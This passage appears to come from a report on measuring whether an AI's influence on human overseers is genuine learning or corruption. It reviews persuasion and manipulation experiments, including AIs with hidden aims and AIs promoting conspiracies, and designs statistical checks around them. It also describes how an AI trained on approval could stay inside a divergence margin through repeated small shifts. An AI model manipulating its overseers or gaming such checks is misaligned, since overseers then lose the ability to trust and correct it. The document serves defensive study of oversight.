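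They reported the results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the number of people it happened to divided by the number it did not happen to. In the policy experiments, 174 of the 553 people who disagreed with the cards at the start switched sides, so the odds were 174 / 379, or 0.46. Among people who talked to the AI when it had no manipulative instructions, 232 of 508 switched, so the odds were 232 / 276, or 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI and the cards had the same effect.

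In each cell below, the first figure is for the AI with manipulative instructions and the second is for the AI without them. Bold figures have a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became stronger | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
| Switched sides | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
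| Signed a petition or asked for advice | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The AI had a much larger effect than the cards on investment choices and a moderately larger one on policy opinions. In health, the AI without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did.

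The researchers slanted the cards too. In the policy experiments, each person saw only statements for the policy or only statements against it. These ratios therefore measure what conversation with the AI adds to one-sided reading, not the AI's whole effect. As with the housing group that received the AI's one-sided facts, a small difference would not show that either group was well informed.

The slanted cards persuaded 31 per cent of people who began on the other side to switch in the policy experiments, 35 per cent in finance and 46 per cent in health. In health, the cards carried what looked like reviews from other users, which Akbulut and colleagues think may have made them more convincing than the analysts' opinions and search summaries used in the other experiments. People also found the health AI repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because of its safety training. The low ratios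 in health may therefore be due as much to persuasive cards as to an unpersuasive AI. A developer who runs a similar comparison should report how far each group moved, as well as the difference between them.

The experiments also suggest that an AI's tactics alone are not a reliable measure of its influence. When instructed to be manipulative, the AI used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its policy messages, compared with 8.8 per cent without those instructions. Yet the share of people who switched sides did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while attacks on an out-group were associated with more.

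In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the amount of manipulation four published methods detected in conversations with an AI did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and some of them talked to a version with a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it or promoting paid products. The detection methods are still useful, because a manipulative message may be wrong even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs. But a developer who wants to know how far an AI has moved its overseers must measure their verdicts.

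Results from one group of people may not apply to another. In the Google DeepMind experiments, participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to act on their opinions, even though their opinions had strengthened less. A developer whose overseers work in India should therefore recruit the reference group there too.

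### Moving people towards and away from the truth

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied belief in conspiracy theories, where researchers can usually tell whether a change of opinion is an improvement. On policy questions, they can measure only how far opinions moved. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate its truth from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so a fall in belief was nearly always an improvement.

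The table gives the average change in belief in three of their four experiments, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the difference in size between the two effects is not statistically significant. On average, people moved about as far from the truth as towards it, so the size of a verdict change is a poor guide to whether overseers have learned something. Participants' own impressions were also a poor guide. They rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against the theories, and it raised their trust in AI more.

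The direction of the argument mattered more for very large changes. In the experiment without safeguards, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. A few large changes on a panel might therefore be a slightly better sign than many small ones, at least on questions of fact. Whether this also holds for questions about values is unknown.

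Telling the AI to be accurate reduced its influence. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory once it began to present accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it had 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. It still had some effect because true facts can be one-sided, like the five favourable cities in the earlier housing example.

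In a fourth experiment, researchers tested newer models and this time allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for the theories. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. A developer's choices about how an AI behaves can therefore greatly change its effect on people's beliefs.

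This experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theories cut the share of people willing to post in support of them by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theories had little effect on posting, even though they had changed people's private beliefs. People may be more careful about what they say in public. If overseers behave similarly, their signed verdicts could move less than their private opinions, so the developer should record both.

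When a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims that people had just heard, their belief fell below its starting level, by 5.8 points in the experiment without safeguards. But those corrections came immediately and from someone who knew which claims were false. A developer who does not know whether an overseer has been misled cannot do the same.

None of the four experiments had a group without AI. Costello and colleagues left one out because, in earlier experiments of this kind, people who talked to an AI about something else hardly changed their beliefs. That comparison is reasonable for measuring persuasion, but it does not show what people would have concluded if they had looked into the theory themselves. Suppose unaided research would have lowered belief by 5 points. Compared with that research, the AI that argued for the theories would have raised belief by 18.6 points, rather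 than 13.6, and the AI that argued against them would have lowered it by only 7.1 points, rather than 12.1. The harmful effect would then be more than twice as large as the beneficial one, instead of looking equal to it.

### Evaluators with no AI, a recommendation, or a recommendation with reasons

Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington had evaluators screen 48 real entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose, and decide which should go forward. The evaluators included 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, which took part in the research. Some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail each entry, others saw the recommendation with written reasons, and a control group judged the same entries without AI.

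Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that AI help made evaluators 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On subjective criteria, evaluators who saw the AI's reasons followed its recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation.

To test whether this improved the decisions, the researchers compared them with those of an independent expert panel. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a more recent version of the research, in which the AI's recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, including entries that the expert panel thought should go forward. They also made evaluators less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The researchers write that the AI's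 explanations worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, an earlier account by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, is more favourable to AI reasons. Its abstract reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. In both accounts, adding reasons increased compliance but did not produce better results than the recommendation alone. The accounts differ on whether recommendations with reasons were still better than no AI, so that result is less certain.

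An expert panel's verdict is also a less certain standard of comparison than a fact-check. The panel can be wrong, and another panel might have chosen differently, as the two NeurIPS committees did with half of the papers that either accepted. Some decisions that look bad may reflect ordinary disagreement between careful people.

Research on questions with definite answers has found similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) varied how persuasive an AI's explanations were in a large experiment on classification tasks. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy over a prediction alone. DHInsights (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which family doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from photographs, and reports that adding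 explanations to an AI's advice might do more harm than good in some situations.

A simple model shows why greater reliance can look like better judgment. Suppose an AI is right with probability a, and an overseer working alone is right with probability u. The overseer follows the AI with probability f, whether or not it is right. The overseer's accuracy is then

f × a + (1 − f) × u.

If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time and the overseer 60 per cent, then following the AI half the time gives an accuracy of 67.5 per cent, and following it 80 per cent of the time gives 72 per cent. But the share of the AI's mistakes that go through unexamined also rises, from 50 to 80 per cent. A developer who wants overseers to catch an AI's mistakes must therefore look separately at the cases in which the AI is wrong.

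### Overseers who checked an AI's answers

In an experiment on oversight, reported in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose subjects they expected few participants to know, because people will often have to check AI systems that know more than they do.

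For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave their final estimates. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

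GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75 per cent. Participants without the research questions were right 74 per cent of the time and those with them 73 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. A participant who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored slightly higher than either group without doing the 16 hours of research.

Participants learned something from the whole process. Before they saw GPT-4's answer, they typically gave the correct option a probability of about 54 per cent, which is close to guessing. They also moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But even when the answer was wrong, their confidence in it rose when they read it and again after they researched the question themselves.

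Their comments suggest why. When people found nothing that contradicted the AI, many took this as evidence that it was right, although a beginner might easily miss the relevant rule on a difficult legal question. One participant who could not settle a question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Specialists reviewed the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and thought that only 39 per cent of its research suggestions would have helped a non-expert find the right answer.

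This experiment shows that an obvious safeguard, asking overseers to do their own research after hearing from the AI, can fail. A housing official who has read an AI's case for taller blocks may spend a day looking for problems, find none, and become more convinced, even if the case is wrong. The official's research is not a substitute for research by someone who has not seen the AI's case.

Recchia and colleagues also reconsidered an encouraging result from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot did better on difficult questions than either people or the chatbot alone. In the factual-knowledge part of that experiment, people who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who got it wrong, and those who sent no messages did best. Recchia and colleagues think many participants gave their own answer when they knew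 it and otherwise trusted the chatbot. This can raise a team's score, but it doesn't protect against wrong answers on questions where only the AI seems to know the answer.

Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Deferring to them is therefore more accurate on average, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, an overseer who always agrees with it will be right just as often but will never catch its errors.

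The experiment cannot show how much of the misplaced confidence came from GPT-4, because both groups saw its answers. A beginner researching the law of evidence for 20 minutes without GPT-4 could find the same general rule, miss the same exception and become just as confident in the wrong answer.

### How close each design comes

The table compares the main experiments with the test described for the housing panel. In the last column, "reflected" means that people without AI thought about the same question, rather than only answering a survey twice.

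| Experiment | Same evidence? | Same time? | Real overseers? | Reference group that reflected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, in earlier polls |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Partly: both sources favoured the same side | No | No | Briefly, by reading cards |
| Costello and colleagues | No group without AI | No group without AI | No | No |
| Lane and colleagues | Yes, apart from the AI's advice | Unclear | Nearly: evaluators of human proposals | Yes, by judging the entries |
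| Recchia and colleagues | No group without AI | No group without AI | Nearly: freelancers paid to check an AI's answers | No |

Recchia and colleagues' experiment would need only one more group to make this comparison. Another 53 people could research the same 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, spending 20 minutes on each question, which would take about 850 hours of paid work. Their answers to the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong would show how often people find the right answer when no AI has pointed them towards the wrong one. Their answers to the other 36 could be used to estimate the discovery rate.

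## How much divergence to tolerate, and what agreement or disagreement proves

A reference group's disagreement is weak evidence of corruption when the discovery rate is low. Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability, can show how weak. The figures here are only an illustration. Suppose that 70 of every 100 verdict changes like the housing panel's are genuine learning and 30 are corruption, ignoring mixtures of the two. Let q be the discovery rate, and assume that a reference group agrees with overseers who have learned something only if it finds the same reason. Let c be the chance that the groups agree although the change was corruption. Then

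P(learning | agreement) = 0.7q / (0.7q + 0.3c)

P(learning | disagreement) = 0.7(1 − q) / (0.7(1 − q) + 0.3(1 − c)).

If q is 0.8 and c is 0.1, the reference group agrees in 56 of the 70 cases of learning and in 3 of the 30 cases of corruption. Learning accounts for 56 of the 59 agreements (95 per cent) but only 14 of the 41 disagreements (34 per cent), so either result is very informative for the developer.

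On a harder question, q might be 0.2. Agreement then raises the probability of learning from 70 to 82 per cent, but disagreement lowers it only to 67 per cent. So disagreement is almost no evidence against learning in the cases where the AI helps most, which are those where it supplies reasons that people would rarely find without it.

The overseers' trust in the AI is also a poor source for the starting figure of 70 per cent. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or did each half the time. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the AI that was always right 67 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the AI that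 was always wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right 38 per cent. A developer would do better to estimate the starting figure by counting how often this AI moves overseers towards the truth on questions with known answers.

### Why agreement can reassure too much

Anything that raises c, such as a bias that people and the AI share, makes agreement weaker evidence. An AI that has learned from human writing may overlook future residents for the same reason that people do, and a reference group will then repeat the error without any contact with the AI. The table shows what happens when c rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

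| q | c | Chance of learning after agreement | Chance of learning after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 95% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 82% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 79% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 48% | 79% |

In the last row, people are more likely to share a mistake (c) than to find a sound reason (q), so, contrary to the usual reading, agreement counts against the exposed overseers and disagreement counts in their favour. Agreement is evidence of learning only if q is greater than c.

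The other cause is indirect exposure, such as through colleagues or search results. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI's case reaches the reference group and persuades it, regardless of the case's quality. With q at 0.8 and c at 0.1, agreement now raises the probability of learning to 84 per cent instead of 95. With q at 0.2, agreement raises it to only 74 per cent, slightly above the starting figure. Disagreement remains equally strong evidence, because indirect exposure removes the same fraction of disagreements under learning as under corruption.

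Independent judgments are worth protecting. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI in ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. In one, a person received the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, the person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. Separate judgment was more accurate in all ten datasets, because people were not good enough at telling good AI advice from bad.

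Drug regulators face a similar danger when a trial aims to show that two medicines work equally well. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains that flaws in such a trial tend to make the medicines look more alike than they are. Carelessness therefore favours the conclusion the researchers want. The agency considers a third group on placebo the best scientific check that the trial could have detected a difference, although such a group is often hard to justify ethically.

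A developer could build in a comparable check. To estimate c, it could give some practice panels an AI instructed to mislead them and count how often the comparison fails to detect this. To estimate q, it could hide a real flaw in a practice draft, have the AI point it out to the panel, and count how often reference groups find it on their own. The participants would need a full explanation afterwards. Planted errors may be easier to catch than errors an AI and its overseers share, so this estimate of c is probably too low.

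### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Real groups produce percentages, so the developer also has to decide when two percentages count as agreement. Suppose that 70 of 100 exposed overseers approve the housing draft, compared with 103 of 200 people in two reference groups that the developer has pooled. All the groups started at 30 per cent. The gap is 18.5 points, and if every verdict is independent, its standard error is

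√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.515 × 0.485 / 200) = 0.058, or 5.8 points.

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 7 to 30 points. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, people who deliberate together influence each other, so the interval must allow for the correlation between verdicts within each group. This *intraclass correlation* is also the share of the variation in verdicts that lies between groups. If everyone deliberated in groups of ten and the correlation were 0.2, an assumed value, groups would typically lean about 22 points above or below the average. The standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 1.67, and the interval would run from about −0.5 to 37.5 points. The 300 people would provide about as much information as 107 independent ones.

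A conventional test would now show no significant difference, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a gap of 37 points, so the developer has shown neither that the groups differ nor that they agree.

Scientists often confuse failing to find an effect with showing that there is none. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, re-examined 15 findings of no effect that a large project had tried to replicate in cancer biology. The project counted 11 of the replications as successes because neither the original nor the new result was statistically significant. When Pawel and colleagues tested whether both studies had ruled out a large effect, only 4 passed, even with a generous definition of "large". They also point out that anyone can get a non-significant result by running a small enough study. If a non-significant difference counted as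 a pass, a company that wants its AI to pass would have an incentive to run a small study.

*Equivalence testing* puts the burden of proof on the claim that the groups agree. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the procedure for psychologists. The developer first chooses a tolerance margin, say 10 points either way, then tests two hypotheses, that the true gap is at least +10 and that it is −10 or lower. If the data reject both at the 5 per cent level, the groups agree closely enough for practical purposes. Equivalently, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval must lie between −10 and +10.

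The housing result fails because the data do not establish that the true gap is within the 10-point margin, though they do not establish that it is larger either. The 90 per cent interval runs from 9 to 28 points if verdicts are independent, and from about 3 to 34 if people deliberated in groups of ten. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a three-sided test, which checks at once whether a gap lies below, within or above the margin. Here the result is inconclusive, so the developer needs more data.

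It might need a great deal more. For two groups of equal size, Lakens gives the approximate number of people in each as

n = 2(z_α + z_β/2)² / d²,

where d is the margin in standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no verdict is 50 points when opinion is evenly split, so a 10-point margin makes d equal to 0.2. For a test at the 5 per cent level with 90 per cent *power*, meaning a 90 per cent chance of confirming agreement that really exists, both z values are 1.645.

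| Margin | People per group, independent verdicts | People per group, deliberating in tens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 2,200 | about 6,100 |
| 10 points | about 540 | about 1,500 |
| 20 points | about 135 | about 380 |

The last column is again calculated with an intraclass correlation of 0.2. Discussion groups of five would reduce the 1,500 to about 970. All these figures are for a true gap of zero. If the gap is 5 points, perhaps because the exposed overseers learned something minor, confirming that it lies within a 10-point margin takes about 1,700 people per group, even with independent verdicts.

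Few developers could find 3,000 qualified people to judge one housing draft. They could instead combine results from many drafts, using a smaller panel and reference group for each. This would show whether the AI tends to push verdicts in one direction, but not whether it did so on any particular draft.

### Choosing the margin

With so many people to recruit, a developer will be tempted to choose a wider margin that a smaller sample can test. Lakens allows something close to this when researchers have no theoretical or practical grounds for a margin. With 100 people per group and 80 per cent power, that margin would be 0.41 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points on an evenly split question. The European Medicines Agency rejects the practice. It wants researchers to fix and justify the margin before they see the data, and to admit when a trial of feasible size cannot rule out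 a difference that matters rather than adopt an arbitrary margin they can achieve. The agency's stricter rule suits AI oversight better, because the developer usually gains if its own AI passes.

Baseline divergence, the amount by which two reference groups differ from each other, is a more principled starting point. It seems unfair to require exposed overseers to agree with a reference group more closely than that. On the assumptions above, two unaided groups of ten would typically finish about 30 points apart, so a 20-point difference between one exposed group and one reference group is not unusual.

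But that does not justify a 30-point margin for averages. Differences between unaided groups go in both directions and largely cancel out over many groups, while an AI's push may go the same way every time. The developer has already widened the confidence interval to allow for the random differences, so adding them to the margin would count them twice. Baseline divergence mainly helps the developer decide how many groups to recruit. How much consistent influence to accept depends instead on the harm it could do.

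The developer can judge that harm by working out how many more bad drafts the margin would let through. In the earlier example, half of all drafts were bad and unaided panels approved 20% of the bad ones. If an AI raises that rate to 30%, 50 more bad drafts pass for every 1,000 drafts that panels consider. That may be tolerable if the drafts set parking rules that the city can amend next year. It is much less tolerable if they authorise demolition, or if the verdicts decide whether a company releases an AI system that it cannot recall.

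A margin in percentage points can also hide a serious change in rare approvals. Suppose reference groups approve 2 per cent of dangerous plans and exposed overseers approve 8 per cent. The gap is only 6 points, but four times as many dangerous plans go through. A limit on the ratio would catch this. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, which concerns machine-learning models in healthcare, treats two rates as equivalent if their ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25.

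The direction of a gap matters too. Hewitt and colleagues singled out shifts that benefit an AI's maker for concern, and Bayes' rule supports this. Even before anyone compares the groups, such a shift is more likely to be corruption, because someone had a motive to cause it. If this lowers the starting probability of learning from 70 to 50 per cent, then with q at 0.8 and c at 0.1, a disagreement leaves an 18 per cent chance of learning instead of 34.

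Lakens notes that the margin does not have to be symmetrical. The developer might accept a shift of 15 points against its own interest but only 5 in its favour. But an AI's interests can be harder to identify than a company's. For example, an AI might prefer drafts that are easy for it to write, which few people would think to list as an interest.

An AI trained on the overseers' approval might also learn to stay just inside the margin. Suppose the developer runs five rounds with the same panel and measures each change from the panel's previous verdicts. Five shifts of 8 points could move approval by 40 points without exceeding a 10-point limit in any round. The developer can prevent this by always measuring from the verdicts the panel gave before its first contact with the AI, and by limiting the total change.

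The case for a strict margin is that small AI influences add up in a way that scattered human errors do not. The same AI may advise thousands of panels, and if their verdicts train the next version, training can come to reward a slight bias.

Supporters of a lenient margin can point to the first calculation. If q is 0.2 and c is 0.1, 83 of every 100 verdict changes end in disagreement, and 56 of those 83 are genuine learning. A developer who discarded all 83 would lose about two sound changes for each corrupt one removed. Carroll and colleagues accept a similar drawback when they flag whatever departs from their safe shifts.

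The developer can resolve much of this dispute by setting one margin of divergence for investigating a verdict and another for rejecting it. The first can be strict, because a false alarm wastes only some time. Divergence alone should not be enough to reject a verdict unless the decision is urgent and irreversible. In that case, it is safer to leave things as they are until someone can explain the divergence.

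### What to do after a divergence

The four versions of matched evidence can separate the effects of facts, arguments and conversation, but they require several extra groups for every question. Waiting for a divergence and then testing the most likely explanations takes less work.

The developer can begin by giving the reference group the AI's reason as plain text. If the group's verdict moves towards that of the exposed overseers, the group probably hadn't thought of the reason. If it doesn't move, the AI's manner may have swayed the exposed overseers, or the text may have left out something useful, such as the AI's answers to questions. If the group's approval falls, it may have noticed a flaw that the exposed overseers missed, and the developer should show them the objection.

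Text is unlikely to close the whole gap, even if only the reason matters. The November 2026 version of *Just the facts* adds an experiment in which 903 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, read one message it had written for them, or talked with it about something else. The single message had about 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect (plausible range 58 to 101 per cent). In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share was about two-thirds. At those rates, a good text should close 12 to 15 points of the 18.5-point housing gap. It might close less, because the GPT-5.2 messages answered each reader's own arguments, while the whole reference group would read the same page.

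The new version also reports that persuasion without evidence or argument lowered belief by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for an ordinary dialogue.

A bad reason can also persuade people in writing, so the developer should give another reference group an equally fluent argument with a known flaw. If that argument moves people just as far, their response to the AI's reason is weak evidence of its quality. Checking each fact is not enough either. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 10.7 points with the safeguards removed, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 when the AI was told to be accurate.

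The next step is the test described earlier, in which fresh groups work with AIs on opposite sides. A simple calculation can separate the AIs' advocacy from everything else. Let s be the part of the change that does not depend on the AI's side, and a the pull of the AI's advocacy. If both AIs pull equally hard, then

change with the AI in favour = s + a

change with the AI against = s − a,

so s is the average of the two changes and a is half the difference between them. The reference groups' approval rose by 21.5 points without AI. Suppose approval rises by 40 points with the AI in favour and by 4 with the AI against. Then s is 22 and a is 18, so almost everything beyond the unaided change was advocacy. If approval rises by 40 and 32 points instead, s is 36 and a is only 4. People then move towards approval whichever side the AI takes, and further than they do alone, which suggests that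 the conversations bring out something in the draft's favour.

This test can fail to detect that a question has a right answer. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, where nearly all the conspiracy theories were false, s should have been clearly negative. It was about +0.8 with safeguards removed, and −3.2 when both sides were told to use only accurate arguments. Without the conversations in which the AI refused to promote the theory, the second figure shrinks to about −1.5. A developer should therefore hold both AIs to accurate arguments, recruit many people, and not conclude that a question has no right answer just because each group followed its own AI. Jones and colleagues also found little advantage for the truth, except when people were already very confident of their answer.

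One of the two AIs may argue more persuasively than the other. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four AI models for their views on moral and other contested questions, then had them argue both sides. The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they already favoured. The judge was another AI, so people may respond differently. Still, if a model favours the draft, its case for approval may be stronger than its case against, and s will look too favourable. The developer can ask each model for its view beforehand, wording the question several ways, and use models that lean in opposite directions.

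A variation is to let the same people hear both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate between two AIs, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a session with one AI that argued for a single answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on little-known scientific and technological developments, where accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate and did not improve after a session with one AI. If the exposed panel's verdict also wins after a debate, it deserves more confidence. But people in the second study were still wrong about 42 per cent of the time after a debate, and neither study tested questions of value.

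The two follow-ups are more informative together:

| Reference group reads the AI's reason | Groups hear AIs on opposite sides | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the panel | Both reach the panel's verdict | A sound reason, or a mistake that people and AIs share |
| Moves towards the panel | Each follows its own AI | A persuasive argument with an equally persuasive reply |
| Does not move | Both reach the panel's verdict | Something useful in the conversation that the text left out |
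| Does not move | Each follows its own AI | The AI's advocacy or manner rather than its reasons |

In the second case, the developer should put both arguments to the original panel before using the panel's verdict. In the fourth, the developer should set the verdict aside and ask people who have not worked with the AI.

Even the first follow-up can distinguish learning from corruption better than the original comparison did. When q was 0.2, disagreement left the probability of learning at 67 per cent. Suppose, again for illustration, that the AI's text changes a reference group's verdict in nine out of ten cases of learning and four out of ten cases of corruption. The probability of learning then rises to 82 per cent if the group's verdict changes and falls to 26 per cent if it doesn't.
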